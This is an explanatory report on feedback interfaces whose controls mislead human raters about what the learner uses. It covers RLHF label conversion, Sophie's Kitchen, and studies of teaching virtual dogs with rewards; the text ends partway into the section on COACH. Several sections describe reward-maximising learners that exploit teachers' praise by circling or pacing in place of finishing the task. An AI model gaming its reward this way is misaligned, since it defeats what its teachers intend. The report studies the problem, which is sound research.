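# Feedback Interfaces That Mislead Raters About What the Learner Uses

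## How a rater's input becomes a training signal

Many machine-learning systems learn partly from human judgment. A person marks a photograph as containing a dog, rewards a robot for a good move or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a training program adjusts the system to fit that judgment. This person, called a rater, may be a paid annotator, a crowdworker, a volunteer in an experiment or a customer who presses a button in an app. Raters give their judgments through a feedback interface, which is the screen or form with its controls and instructions.

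Raters see the interface but not the program that processes their input. That program may use one field of a form and ignore the rest, or reduce a finely graded scale to a yes or no. There is little research on the effects of this. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models with human judgments, calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked how to measure an interface's effect in the data, and the 2026 textbook still lists the question as open.

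### From the click to the label

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a rater sees two chat model answers side by side, both responding to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but it recommends a storage time that could make someone ill. Below the answers is an eight-point scale from "A is much better" on the left to "B is much better" on the right, with a comment box underneath.

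The rater wants to convey that B is unsafe, that A is a little curt, and that the danger matters far more than the curtness. No single control can record all of that. The rater clicks the leftmost position and types "storage time in B is dangerous" into the box.

The click creates a record, typically one row in a database. The row holds the question, the two answers, the number 1 for the leftmost position, the comment, an identifier for the rater and perhaps the time spent. So far the system has kept everything the rater entered.

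A conversion rule, often a few lines of code, then turns the rating into a label. In this example, it converts positions 1 to 4 to "A chosen, B rejected" and positions 5 to 8 to the reverse. The code does not read the comment column. According to Lambert, reducing graded answers to chosen and rejected is the most common practice. The result is the consumed label, the value that enters the training computation. Here it is a single bit, which records A over B. A rater who had hesitated, clicked position 4 and left the comment box empty would have produced the same bit.

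Conversion can also produce more labels than the rater gave judgments. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions, labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. The team split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so four answers produced 6 comparisons and nine produced 36. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a tool in which raters compare groups of an agent's behaviours on a chart, and software turns these comparisons into rankings before training. A rater who prefers one group to another may not have looked closely at every behaviour in either group.

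*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "translation algorithm" for the step that turns a rater's input into a training signal. It notes that a new type of feedback generally requires changing the interface, the processing code and the reward model together.

### From the label to the loss

The label from the rice question goes to a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a chat model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the chat model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat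 model towards answers with higher scores. The rater's click directly changes only the reward model, whose scores then steer the chat model on questions the rater never saw.

To get from a choice to a score, the developers need a preference model, an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quantity they want to infer. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength, p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). An item three times as strong as its rival should therefore win three comparisons in four. Reward models write the strength as p = e^r, where e is about 2.718 and the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives the usual form:

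P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is modeled as P = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same question. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), turns any difference d into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding ten to both scores leaves P unchanged, so a score on its own doesn't measure how good an answer is.

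Training also needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is:

L = −[z · log P + (1 − z) · log(1 − P)]

L is the loss, log is the natural logarithm, P is the probability from the formula above, and z is the consumed label, which is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. For the rice question, z is 1, so the second term is zero and L = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

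Suppose the reward model initially scores the friendlier answer higher, with r(A) = 0.2 and r(B) = 0.5. Then P is about 0.43 and the loss is about 0.85. The training program changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons, which tends to raise A's score relative to B's. With r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.2, P would be about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31.

The rater's input enters this formula only through z. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − z, so its size depends on how far the reward model's current prediction is from the label, not on how strongly the rater felt. A reward model can still score some answers far above others, but under Bradley-Terry a large gap represents consistent choices. For example, an answer that wins three comparisons in four against another scores about 1.1 higher. Consistency differs from intensity because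 raters may agree unanimously on a trivial improvement and split over a serious one. The two often go together, which may be part of why Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

### Classifiers and agents

Some learners classify items instead of comparing them. Given a photograph, a classifier returns a probability for each label. The same cross-entropy formula applies, with P as the classifier's probability for "dog" and z as 1 if the rater said "dog". The label's meaning, or "label semantics", depends on the question and the options the rater saw. For example, "no" means something different in reply to "Is this a picture of a dog?" than in reply to "Is there a dog anywhere in this picture?", though both answers may be recorded as 0.

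An agent trained on numerical reward, such as a robot or game character, acts step by step and receives rewards along the way. It is trained to behave in ways that make the total reward large. The total is usually a discounted sum, R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + ..., where R(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Values of γ below 1 make later rewards count for less. If a person supplies the rewards with a button, each press becomes an R(t). Lambert and colleagues trace this approach to control engineering, where a cost or reward function had a clear notion of success, such as minimum energy use. A person's button presses may not have one. The person may mean a press as advice or encouragement, but the sum counts it only as reward.

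### What a control seems to let people do

Designers use the word "affordance" for what a control invites users to do. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined it to describe what an environment offers an animal. For example, stairs afford climbing to a creature with long enough legs. In Gibson's sense, an affordance is a relation between a thing and an actor, and it exists whether or not anyone notices it. Donald Norman brought the word into design in a 1988 book. In his later essay *Affordances and Design*, he regretted not having written "perceived affordance", since a designer cares mostly about what users think they can do. Users can click on any pixel of a screen, but it matters more whether they think clicking there is meaningful.

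Real and perceived affordances can differ. In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) calls an affordance hidden when it exists but nothing indicates it, and false when appearances suggest an action that is not available. For example, a vertical door handle suggests pulling even when the door is locked.

Some feedback interfaces include a comment box whose text is never used in training. Raters can type in the box, but it falsely suggests that their comments teach the learner something. This is worse than a locked door, because a person who pulls the handle finds out at once that it won't open, while a rater sees the page move on as usual and can write another hundred comments without finding out.

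A rater's input can differ from what the learner uses in four ways. These categories are meant for comparing the cases in this report and are not an established taxonomy.

| Mismatch | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded input | The interface collects the input and training does not use it. | A rater explains every choice in a box that the training code never opens. |
| Merged input | The pipeline converts distinct answers to the same label. | "Good" and "excellent" both become 1. |
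| Reinterpreted input | Training uses the input with a meaning the rater did not intend. | A user gives one star because the page loaded slowly, and the answer's score drops. |
| Unannounced use | An action serves as feedback although the person did not mean or know it to be feedback. | A user copies an answer to mock it in an email, and the system counts the copying as approval. |

The rice question already has two of these, since the pipeline discarded the comment and merged "much better" with "slightly better". Reinterpretation would occur if another team treated every chosen answer as a model of a correct one. The rater judged only that A beat B, and both answers may be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct in any absolute sense. Unannounced use is the counterpart of Gaver's hidden affordance, an action whose effect nothing on the screen indicates.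 Lambert and colleagues mention page-view time, closing a tab and repeating a question as behaviour that can stand in for a stated preference.

Merging is worth naming separately from discarding, even though it discards the difference between two answers, because a merged answer still moves the learner in the direction the rater meant. A rater who checked whether the control worked would therefore conclude that it did. The kinds of harm also differ, since discarding wastes effort and information, while reinterpretation can push the learner the wrong way.

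### Error and honest disagreement

Many bad labels have nothing to do with a misleading interface. Raters make mistakes, and they also differ. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human label variation, where annotators give the same item different labels for valid reasons, from annotation error, where the reasons are invalid. To tell the two apart, the study had annotators explain each label and then, in a second round, judge whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. Disagreement is common in the data that trains chat models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports an earlier finding that raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

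An interface mismatch can occur even when raters make no errors and agree with each other. If a hundred careful raters all clicked the leftmost position on the rice question for the same good reason, the pipeline would still discard all hundred comments. Asking them again would not help, because the same code would convert the same answers in the same way.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit of consistency checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently over time while answering a different question from the one the developers had in mind. Their main concern is an earlier step in the process, whether raters hold a preference at all or make one up on the spot. This concern is serious because, in their experiments, leaving out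 the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But however strictly a team screens its raters, it could still discard what the remaining ones type into the comment box.

Misleading interfaces are harder to distinguish from rater error than from rater disagreement. Xu and colleagues count misread instructions and technical faults in the interface among the causes of annotation error. That seems right for the occasional rater who skims the guidelines, but when most raters misread a form in the same way, the form is the more likely cause.

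Conversion can also distort how much raters appear to disagree. Two raters who choose 4 and 5 on the eight-point scale both find the answers nearly equal, but their ratings are converted to opposite labels. Ratings of 1 and 4 get the same label, even though they are three steps apart.

### When unused input still helps

A feedback field may be useful even if training ignores it. A rater who must write down what is wrong with answer B has to find the sentence about storage time, and may notice a danger that a quick reading would have missed. Training doesn't use the comment, but writing it can change which answer the rater chooses. Some interface features exist only to improve the rater's judgment in this way. *DxHF* (2025) presents a tool that splits each answer into separate claims and highlights them as the rater hovers over the text, which makes the differences easier to find. Its stated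 aim is to get more reliable feedback from both careful and hurried annotators.

A team could test whether a particular comment box has this effect by giving the box to half its raters and checking both groups' clicks against questions with known answers. Even a box that passed would be risky if raters believed that their comments trained the model. A rater who believed this might favor the shorter answer A only slightly, or even pick the friendlier B, and rely on the comment for the warning about the rice.

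## Sophie's Kitchen: clickable objects that the learner ignored

In the 2006 study *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab had people teach a simulated robot using a control that did less than the instructions described. The robot, Sophie, was a character in a video game called Sophie's Kitchen and had to learn to bake a cake. Designers of earlier robots and game characters that learned from a person's rewards had assumed that people use reward as the learning algorithm does, as a judgment of what the learner has just done. The study was designed to test that assumption.

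### The game and its controls

Sophie stood between a shelf, a table and an oven, and had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot could turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object, and it could hold only one thing at a time. To succeed, it had to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had roughly 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1 and reset the kitchen.

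The 18 participants could only send Sophie rewards with the mouse. They could not give her orders or move anything themselves. Dragging up made a green box for a positive reward, and dragging down made a red box for a negative one. Releasing the button sent the reward as a number between −1 and 1. Sophie kept acting meanwhile, and if several rewards arrived within one step, the program used only the last.

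Participants could also attach a reward to an object. According to their instructions, pressing the mouse button on an object "tells Sophie your message is about that object", while a click anywhere else applied to everything in general. Objects lit up under the pointer to confirm the choice. The program logged the chosen object but applied the reward to the whole state of the kitchen, as it did with every reward.

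The researchers did this on purpose. Thomaz (2006) explains in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the project, that the click was there to test whether people prefer to comment on one part of a scene rather than all of it. In Gaver's terms it was a false affordance, and it was persuasive because the written instructions described it and the screen responded to it. Since the design was deliberate, the study can show what people do when they encounter such a control, but not how often designers build one by accident.

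### One step of Q-learning

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if Sophie takes that action there and chooses well afterwards. After each action, the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

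Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and r is the reward. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ was 0.75. The learning rate α was 0.3, so each correction closed 30% of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. Sophie chose its next action at random from those with the highest estimates.

Suppose Sophie is at the shelf, holding the eggs, and puts them back. The player thinks the bowl should come first, clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of +0.8. The game also charged 0.04 for every step that fell short of the goal, to encourage short sequences. If the program simply adds the two, r is 0.76. Say the old estimate for putting the eggs back was 0.10, and the best action now available has an estimate of 0.20. Then:

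new Q = 0.10 + 0.3 × [0.76 + 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.10] = 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.343

The estimate for putting the eggs back has more than tripled, to 0.343. The formula uses the state, action, reward and next state, but not the clicked object, so the result would have been the same if the player had clicked on the flour or a bare patch of wall.

Two of the mismatches from the previous section affected the player's message. The program discarded the object, and it applied the reward to the last action when the player meant it for the next one. The estimate for picking up the bowl has not changed. Picking up the eggs again may even become more attractive, because it leads to a state where one action is now worth 0.343, and three quarters of that value counts towards picking them up.

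Using the clicked object would have solved only part of this problem. Even if the program had followed the instructions exactly and treated +0.8 as feedback about the bowl, it would still have applied the reward to something that had already happened to the bowl.

### What the players did

If people used object rewards as feedback, the rewards should have concerned the object Sophie had used last, but for 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half did. Thomaz and colleagues also looked for rewards that only guidance could explain. They chose rewards for the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, because no useful step in the recipe ends with an empty bowl or tray back on the shelf. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards. In interviews, many participants confirmed that they had clicked on objects to show Sophie what to use next or what to leave alone.

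The count of 15 probably includes some people who were not guiding Sophie. It includes anyone who did this even once, and some interviewees said they never understood what an object reward meant to her. But well over half of the participants gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way, which is hard to explain by a few stray clicks.

Thomaz and colleagues stress that the instructions clearly described the messages as feedback, but the wording for object clicks was less clear. It paraphrased a click as "this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to the next action as easily as to the last. An object click was also the closest participants could come to telling Sophie what to do.

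Rewards were positive 69.8% of the time on average. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of their sessions, when the robot was still making many mistakes. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were encouraging the robot as they would a pupil. They also suggest that participants may have stopped giving negative rewards because they thought the robot was ignoring them. A Q-learning agent shows the effect of a reward only when it returns to the same state, so Sophie carried on after a negative reward.

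Many participants tried the object rewards early on but had given them up by the last quarter of training. In interviews, they said these rewards "did not seem to be working". They dropped no other control and had not tired of teaching. Over the whole session they gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters.

It is less clear what participants had noticed. Thomaz and colleagues believe they realised that an object reward had the same effect as a general one. That would have been hard to tell, because Sophie's early behaviour was fairly random and general rewards also took time to show results. More likely, people clicked on the bowl, expected Sophie to reach for it, and saw that this didn't happen. They could notice this because they watched Sophie act throughout a session of about half an hour.

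Watching the learner can also mislead people. If participants did stop giving negative rewards because Sophie didn't seem to respond to them, they abandoned a control that worked. The learning update used every negative reward the same way as any other reward.

The evidence is thin in places. The participants came from the MIT campus community and rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they may have been quicker than most people to suspect that a control had no effect. A software error interrupted four sessions, and some of the analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the task. Nobody counted how many people complained about the object rewards. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an early report of the same experiment, attributes the complaint to "several" users, while the 2006 paper uses "many".

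The study also does not measure how much the false control hindered teaching. Only one participant failed to teach Sophie the task, so discarded clicks and misread guidance did not make teaching impossible. They may have slowed it, but no comparison group had clicks that worked.

### Adding guidance, gaze and undo

The MIT group then changed the game so that the learner could use more of what people were trying to convey. The first change replaced object rewards with a guidance control. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, which the instructions described as a way of saying "Pay attention to this!" Sophie now paused 1.5 seconds before each action. If a guidance message arrived, the robot chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose as before. The left button still sent ordinary rewards, and these still updated the table.

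Thomaz first trained the robots personally, ten with guidance and ten without, on a slightly simplified task. Guidance cut the number of actions needed by 39%. Thomaz then compared two groups of ordinary players, fewer than 30 people in all, and found a 55% reduction. Robots whose players could guide them also had fewer failed attempts and visited about half as many states.

This shows that the misdirected rewards had contained useful information. People knew which object Sophie should pick up, and the robot learned faster once the program could act on that knowledge. However, the improvement measures how much guidance helped, not how much learning had suffered because the program ignored clicks on objects, since the comparison group could send only ordinary feedback. Guidance also improved Sophie's choices directly, regardless of what the table of estimates contained.

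In a second experiment, which Thomaz ran online, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action it currently rated as equally good before acting, so a long series of glances meant that it was undecided. Compared with players who didn't see the gaze, those who did gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie had three or more options, and a smaller share when it had three or fewer. Thomaz concludes that the gaze helped people give guidance when the robot needed it. Timing may explain some of the effect, because more options meant more glances and a longer pause, which gave players more time to click when Sophie was uncertain. In the group without gaze, the pause was always the same length.

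The third change gave negative rewards a visible effect. After a reward below −0.25, Sophie updated its table as usual and then reversed its last action. It turned back, put down what it had picked up, or picked up what it had put down, but it could not undo using one object on another. In an online experiment with 97 players, this undo response reduced failed attempts by 37%.

| Change to the game | Measure | Without the change | With it |
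|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Guidance | Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Guidance | Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Gaze | Share of guidance given with three or more options | 36% | 48% |
| Gaze | Share of guidance given with three or fewer options | 85% | 79% |
| Undo | Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Undo | Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
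| Undo | Actions needed to learn the task | 256 | 224 |

The last difference in the table was not statistically significant. The guidance and undo figures also cannot be compared with each other, because the online game left out the bowl and the spoon to keep sessions short.

In the original game, a negative reward meant only that the last action was bad, but in the version with undo it also meant "go back", which Thomaz argues is closer to what people intend. The lower failure count supports this interpretation, but it doesn't show that people gave better feedback, because a robot that backs away whenever someone objects will fail less often even if its teacher behaves exactly as before.

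### A separate place for encouragement

The high share of positive rewards suggested that people might be using them to cheer Sophie on. A separate control for encouragement might keep messages like "Doing good Sophie!" apart from comments on a particular action, like "That was good!" The group also added this control to the game meant to fix the discarded object clicks, but Thomaz and Breazeal reported in 2005 that the learning algorithm did not yet distinguish encouragement from ordinary rewards.

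MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing a later journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out once players could direct a reward at the robot itself. This supports the idea that part of the surplus praise had been encouragement. The summary gives no figures for this result. It also needs some care because it attributes the 39% saving from guidance to participants in general, whereas in the thesis that number comes from Thomaz's own training sessions.

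A control like this could help even if the learner never used its input. If encouragement goes into a separate channel that the program discards, it no longer inflates the estimates for whatever Sophie was doing at the time. If the program merges the two channels, the encouragement still affects the estimates, and the only benefit is a clearer log for the researchers.

### A later test with 40 participants

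The MIT experiments left open whether people wanted to teach by reward at all. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen because the original source code was unavailable, and had 40 people use two teaching methods in it. One was the MIT design with rewards, guidance, gaze and undo, and the other was their own method, SPARC, which gave the teacher direct control. Under SPARC, Sophie looked at the object or place its next action would involve and waited two seconds. The teacher could let the action go ahead or click on something else to replace it. SPARC had no reward slider, and the program credited 0.25 to every action the teacher let pass and 0.5 to every action the teacher chose.

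Each participant completed three sessions with each method, and half of them started with SPARC. Only five of the 40 participants (12.5%) taught the whole recipe with rewards and guidance. With SPARC, 79 of the 120 sessions succeeded, with less teaching time and fewer failures along the way. Participants also found SPARC less demanding. For the first method each participant used, the average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 9.0 for SPARC and 12.9 for the MIT design. Thirty-eight participants preferred the SPARC robot, and half of all participants explained their preference with words such as "control" or "command". Ten found the MIT design more natural.

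In the original study, by contrast, only one person failed. Senft and colleagues point to their participants' inexperience with machine learning (an average of 1.8 on a five-point scale) and their inconsistency in rewarding correct actions. The rebuilt learner was also weaker. Unlike Q-learning, whose update includes the term γ · max Q(s′, a′), it did not carry value back from later states to earlier ones, so a reward for one step gave no credit to the steps before it. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Q-learning would have performed better. Because both methods used the same weakened learner, the comparison between them is informative, but the 12.5% is weak evidence of how people would have fared in the MIT game. It also matters that the team was testing its own method against someone else's.

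Even so, the preference for direct control fits the first players' clicks on the empty bowl. They had a particular next action in mind, and a reward was a poor way to express it. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* offers a compromise, a learner that accepts feedback on what a robot is about to do as well as on what it has done, so a person can object before any harm occurs.

SPARC also has a mismatch, because it counts silence as approval. A teacher who looks away for two seconds sends a positive reward. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC reinforces an action the teacher misses through inattention, and that the teacher has to correct it later.

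Their observations also complicate the finding that people abandon a control that seems to do nothing. In the rebuilt game, a guidance click worked only if Sophie was facing the object. Participants often settled on one way of using the controls and kept to it for much of the session. Some assumed that the robot could plan ahead and clicked on objects that Sophie could reach only in two steps. When Sophie got stuck in a loop, they kept trying the same thing. A likely reason for the difference is that these clicks sometimes worked, which may be enough to keep people clicking, while an object reward in the original game never steered Sophie. Senft and colleagues recommend that a robot detect input it cannot use and either adapt to it or tell the person what to do instead.

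## Reward and punishment buttons: messages read as numbers

A player who sent Sophie a reward of +0.8 may have meant "that was right", but Q-learning treated the number as a quantity to maximise. For a single choice, both readings lead to the same result, because praise for pressing the left lever makes the learner favour that lever. The results can differ when a learner takes many steps in a row, because it can collect praise in ways the teacher never intended.

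### Praise for walking in a circle

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which reading people intend when they teach. They asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. A dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, avoiding a garden that covered the other four tiles. After each move, participants set a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1). They judged 24 moves, which covered every possible step on the grid, and saw a different dog each time.

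Suppose a teacher praises every step along the path towards the house and every step out of the garden, gives treats for entering the house, and scolds the dog for anything else. A dog that turns into the garden just before the house then receives the following:

| Step | Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
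| 4 | Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Down within the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left out of the garden | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it started and has gained 1.0, which researchers call a positive reward cycle. Walking straight to the house earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and ends the episode after four steps. If the dog has ten steps, it can do one lap first and earn 3.5. With no limit on steps, a reward-maximising dog may never go home. At a discount factor of 0.9, the direct walk is worth 2.08. A shorter lap through just one garden tile also gains 1.0, and walking to it and circling forever is worth 2.88 at the same discount.

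Most participants gave feedback with this flaw. Their responses to the six moves in the table added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. They did not seem to think that scolding would cancel out the praise, because 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing. About half of the participants whose feedback followed a clear pattern taught roughly like the teacher in the example. The other half rewarded a dog for being on the path whichever way it walked, so a reward-maximising dog could pace back and forth.

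A learner that treats feedback as information about each action avoids the loop because it never adds up praise across tiles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) built such a learner in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. One version starts with all 2,592 ways of assigning a move to each tile outside the house. For each one, it calculates how probable the teacher's feedback would be if the teacher wanted that behaviour.

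On the tile next to the house, for example, the dog can go left, right or down, and each move starts with a one in three chance of being correct. Suppose the learner assumes that teachers praise correct moves and scold wrong ones 90% of the time. A scolding for going down cuts the probability of "down" to about 5% and raises the other two to 47% each. Praise for going right then raises "right" to 89%. The calculation does not include the praise available at the start of the path, so that praise gives the dog no reason to go back.

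### Teachers who kept praising

The slider labels in the 2015 study mixed physical treats and shocks with spoken comments, which might have encouraged people to treat the slider as a way of sending messages. Ho and colleagues checked this in 2019 with 80 new participants. Half had a slider with only physical labels (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half had one with only spoken labels (from harsh scolding to strong praise). In the first group, 36 of 40 people produced at least one positive reward cycle, as did 35 of 40 in the second, so changing the labels made no detectable difference. People on the receiving end seem to interpret feedback in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

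People who teach one animal over time, rather than judging isolated moves, might stop praising small steps once the animal knows them. In two further experiments, teachers did reduce their praise, but slowly. In the first, 37 participants trained a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback. On the last day the dog walked the six-step loop, and their feedback for the loop still totaled +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 participants, the dog first performed perfectly for seven days. The total for the loop then fell to +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although participants still praised the correct steps.

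All 37 participants rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, although the feedback had no effect. Sophie's players stopped using a control that did nothing, but they saw no scheduled improvement that they could attribute to it.

The 2019 paper's last three experiments let the learners respond. Each had 180 participants, who taught one of six learning programs for ten game days of up to ten steps. Two of the programs treated feedback as information about actions, and four maximised reward. People taught the whole task to the two that treated feedback as information. They taught all six to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers tended to circle or pace there instead of entering the house. The task itself was not too hard for the reward maximisers, since simulated teachers who rewarded only entering the house, and punished steps into the garden or backwards, could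 train all six programs.

Participants could see their dogs going back and forth but showed no sign of cutting their praise to stop it. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that were best at exploiting it. The pattern also held when the learner never moved at random, and when it appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet.

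This is good evidence that people don't naturally teach as a reward maximiser requires. It is weaker evidence about how often loops would ruin training elsewhere, since Ho and colleagues designed the grid to make the two kinds of learner behave differently. An earlier theoretical paper, *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), explains why the problem could be worse in larger tasks. Every reward for approaching a goal also gives the learner a reason to move away and approach again. The teacher has to cancel this incentive with punishments, and the number needed grows with the number of possible detours.

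### What silence means

Teachers also communicate by not pressing a button. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) sorted teachers by what they did more than half the time after the learner's correct actions and after its incorrect ones.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Count |
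|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

Loftin and colleagues describe these numbers as counts of participants, but the numbers add up to 227 and only 169 people took part. They are probably counts of training sessions, since many people trained more than one learner. Either way, silence meant disapproval in more than half the cases and approval in very few. SPARC assumed the opposite, which was more reasonable in its case because a teacher who can replace a bad action has less reason to let it pass in silence.

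Loftin's team wrote an algorithm called SABL that describes a teacher with three probabilities. The first, ε, is the chance that the teacher misjudges an action. The other two are the chance of staying silent after an action the teacher considers correct, μ+, and after one the teacher considers wrong, μ−. The probability of silence is then:

after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

after an incorrect action: εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

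For a reward-focused teacher with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, silence follows a correct action 18% of the time and an incorrect one 82% of the time, so it is strong evidence that the action was wrong. Swapping the two μ values gives a punishment-focused teacher, whose silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If both values are 0.1, silence follows correct and incorrect actions alike 10% of the time, so it isn't evidence of either.

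SABL must be given μ+ and μ− in advance, but a second algorithm, I-SABL, estimates them from the teacher's behaviour. Suppose repeated rewards have already established that a dog should run left when a rat comes from the left. The program can then check what the teacher did each time the dog ran the wrong way. If the teacher mostly did nothing, the program infers a reward-focused strategy and treats silence after some other move as evidence against that move. In practice, I-SABL considers all values of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1 and weights them by how well they fit the history. It uses these weights to improve its guess about the behaviour the teacher wants, then repeats the calculation with the new guess.

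Loftin's team tested both algorithms in a game where a dog had to chase rats away from a cornfield. The rats appeared at twelve points, and the dog could run in four directions. In the first study, learners using SABL reached fully correct behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for learners that ignored silence and 19% for those that recorded it as a reward of zero. The comparison learners also added up repeated presses, while SABL used only the last one, so the gap does not isolate the effect of interpreting silence.

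The second study, with amateur dog trainers, comes closer to doing that. I-SABL reached fully correct behaviour in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally quick to get half or three quarters of the behaviour right, and I-SABL did better only later. This is expected, because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what silence means. Only 26 people finished training at least one learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

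I-SABL also assumes that a teacher keeps to one strategy. A teacher who rewards often at first and then gets distracted would look reward-focused, so the program would treat the later silences as criticism.

### TAMER: predicting the teacher's reward

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2008, and many later systems build on it. It learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction, without counting rewards that might come later. On the tile next to the house, TAMER predicts +1 for going right and −0.5 for going down, so the dog goes right, into the house. If the learner acts quickly, TAMER divides the credit for each press among several recent actions, because people take time to react.

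Ignoring later rewards removes the loop, but as Ho and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper, it also prevents useful generalisation to future actions. A TAMER dog that found the path blocked could not work out a detour from the fact that the house is good, and would need feedback on the detour itself.

TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation earns the same feedback, however skilled the learner has become. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is false. Online participants trained a virtual dog that they believed was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of that route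 averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

The same step can therefore receive praise on Monday and a scolding on Friday. A learner that averages the two will predict something near zero, which matches neither rating. Fading praise can do more damage. Suppose a clumsy action received +0.5 early on, and the correct action later received +1. As the correct action becomes routine, the teacher's praise for it drops to +0.2. TAMER's prediction for it eventually falls below 0.5, and the learner goes back to the clumsy action. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of such unlearning with a real robot.

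### COACH: feedback compared with current behaviour

The algorithm that MacGlashan's team proposed instead, COACH, treats feedback as a judgment of whether an action was better or worse than what the learner usually does. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

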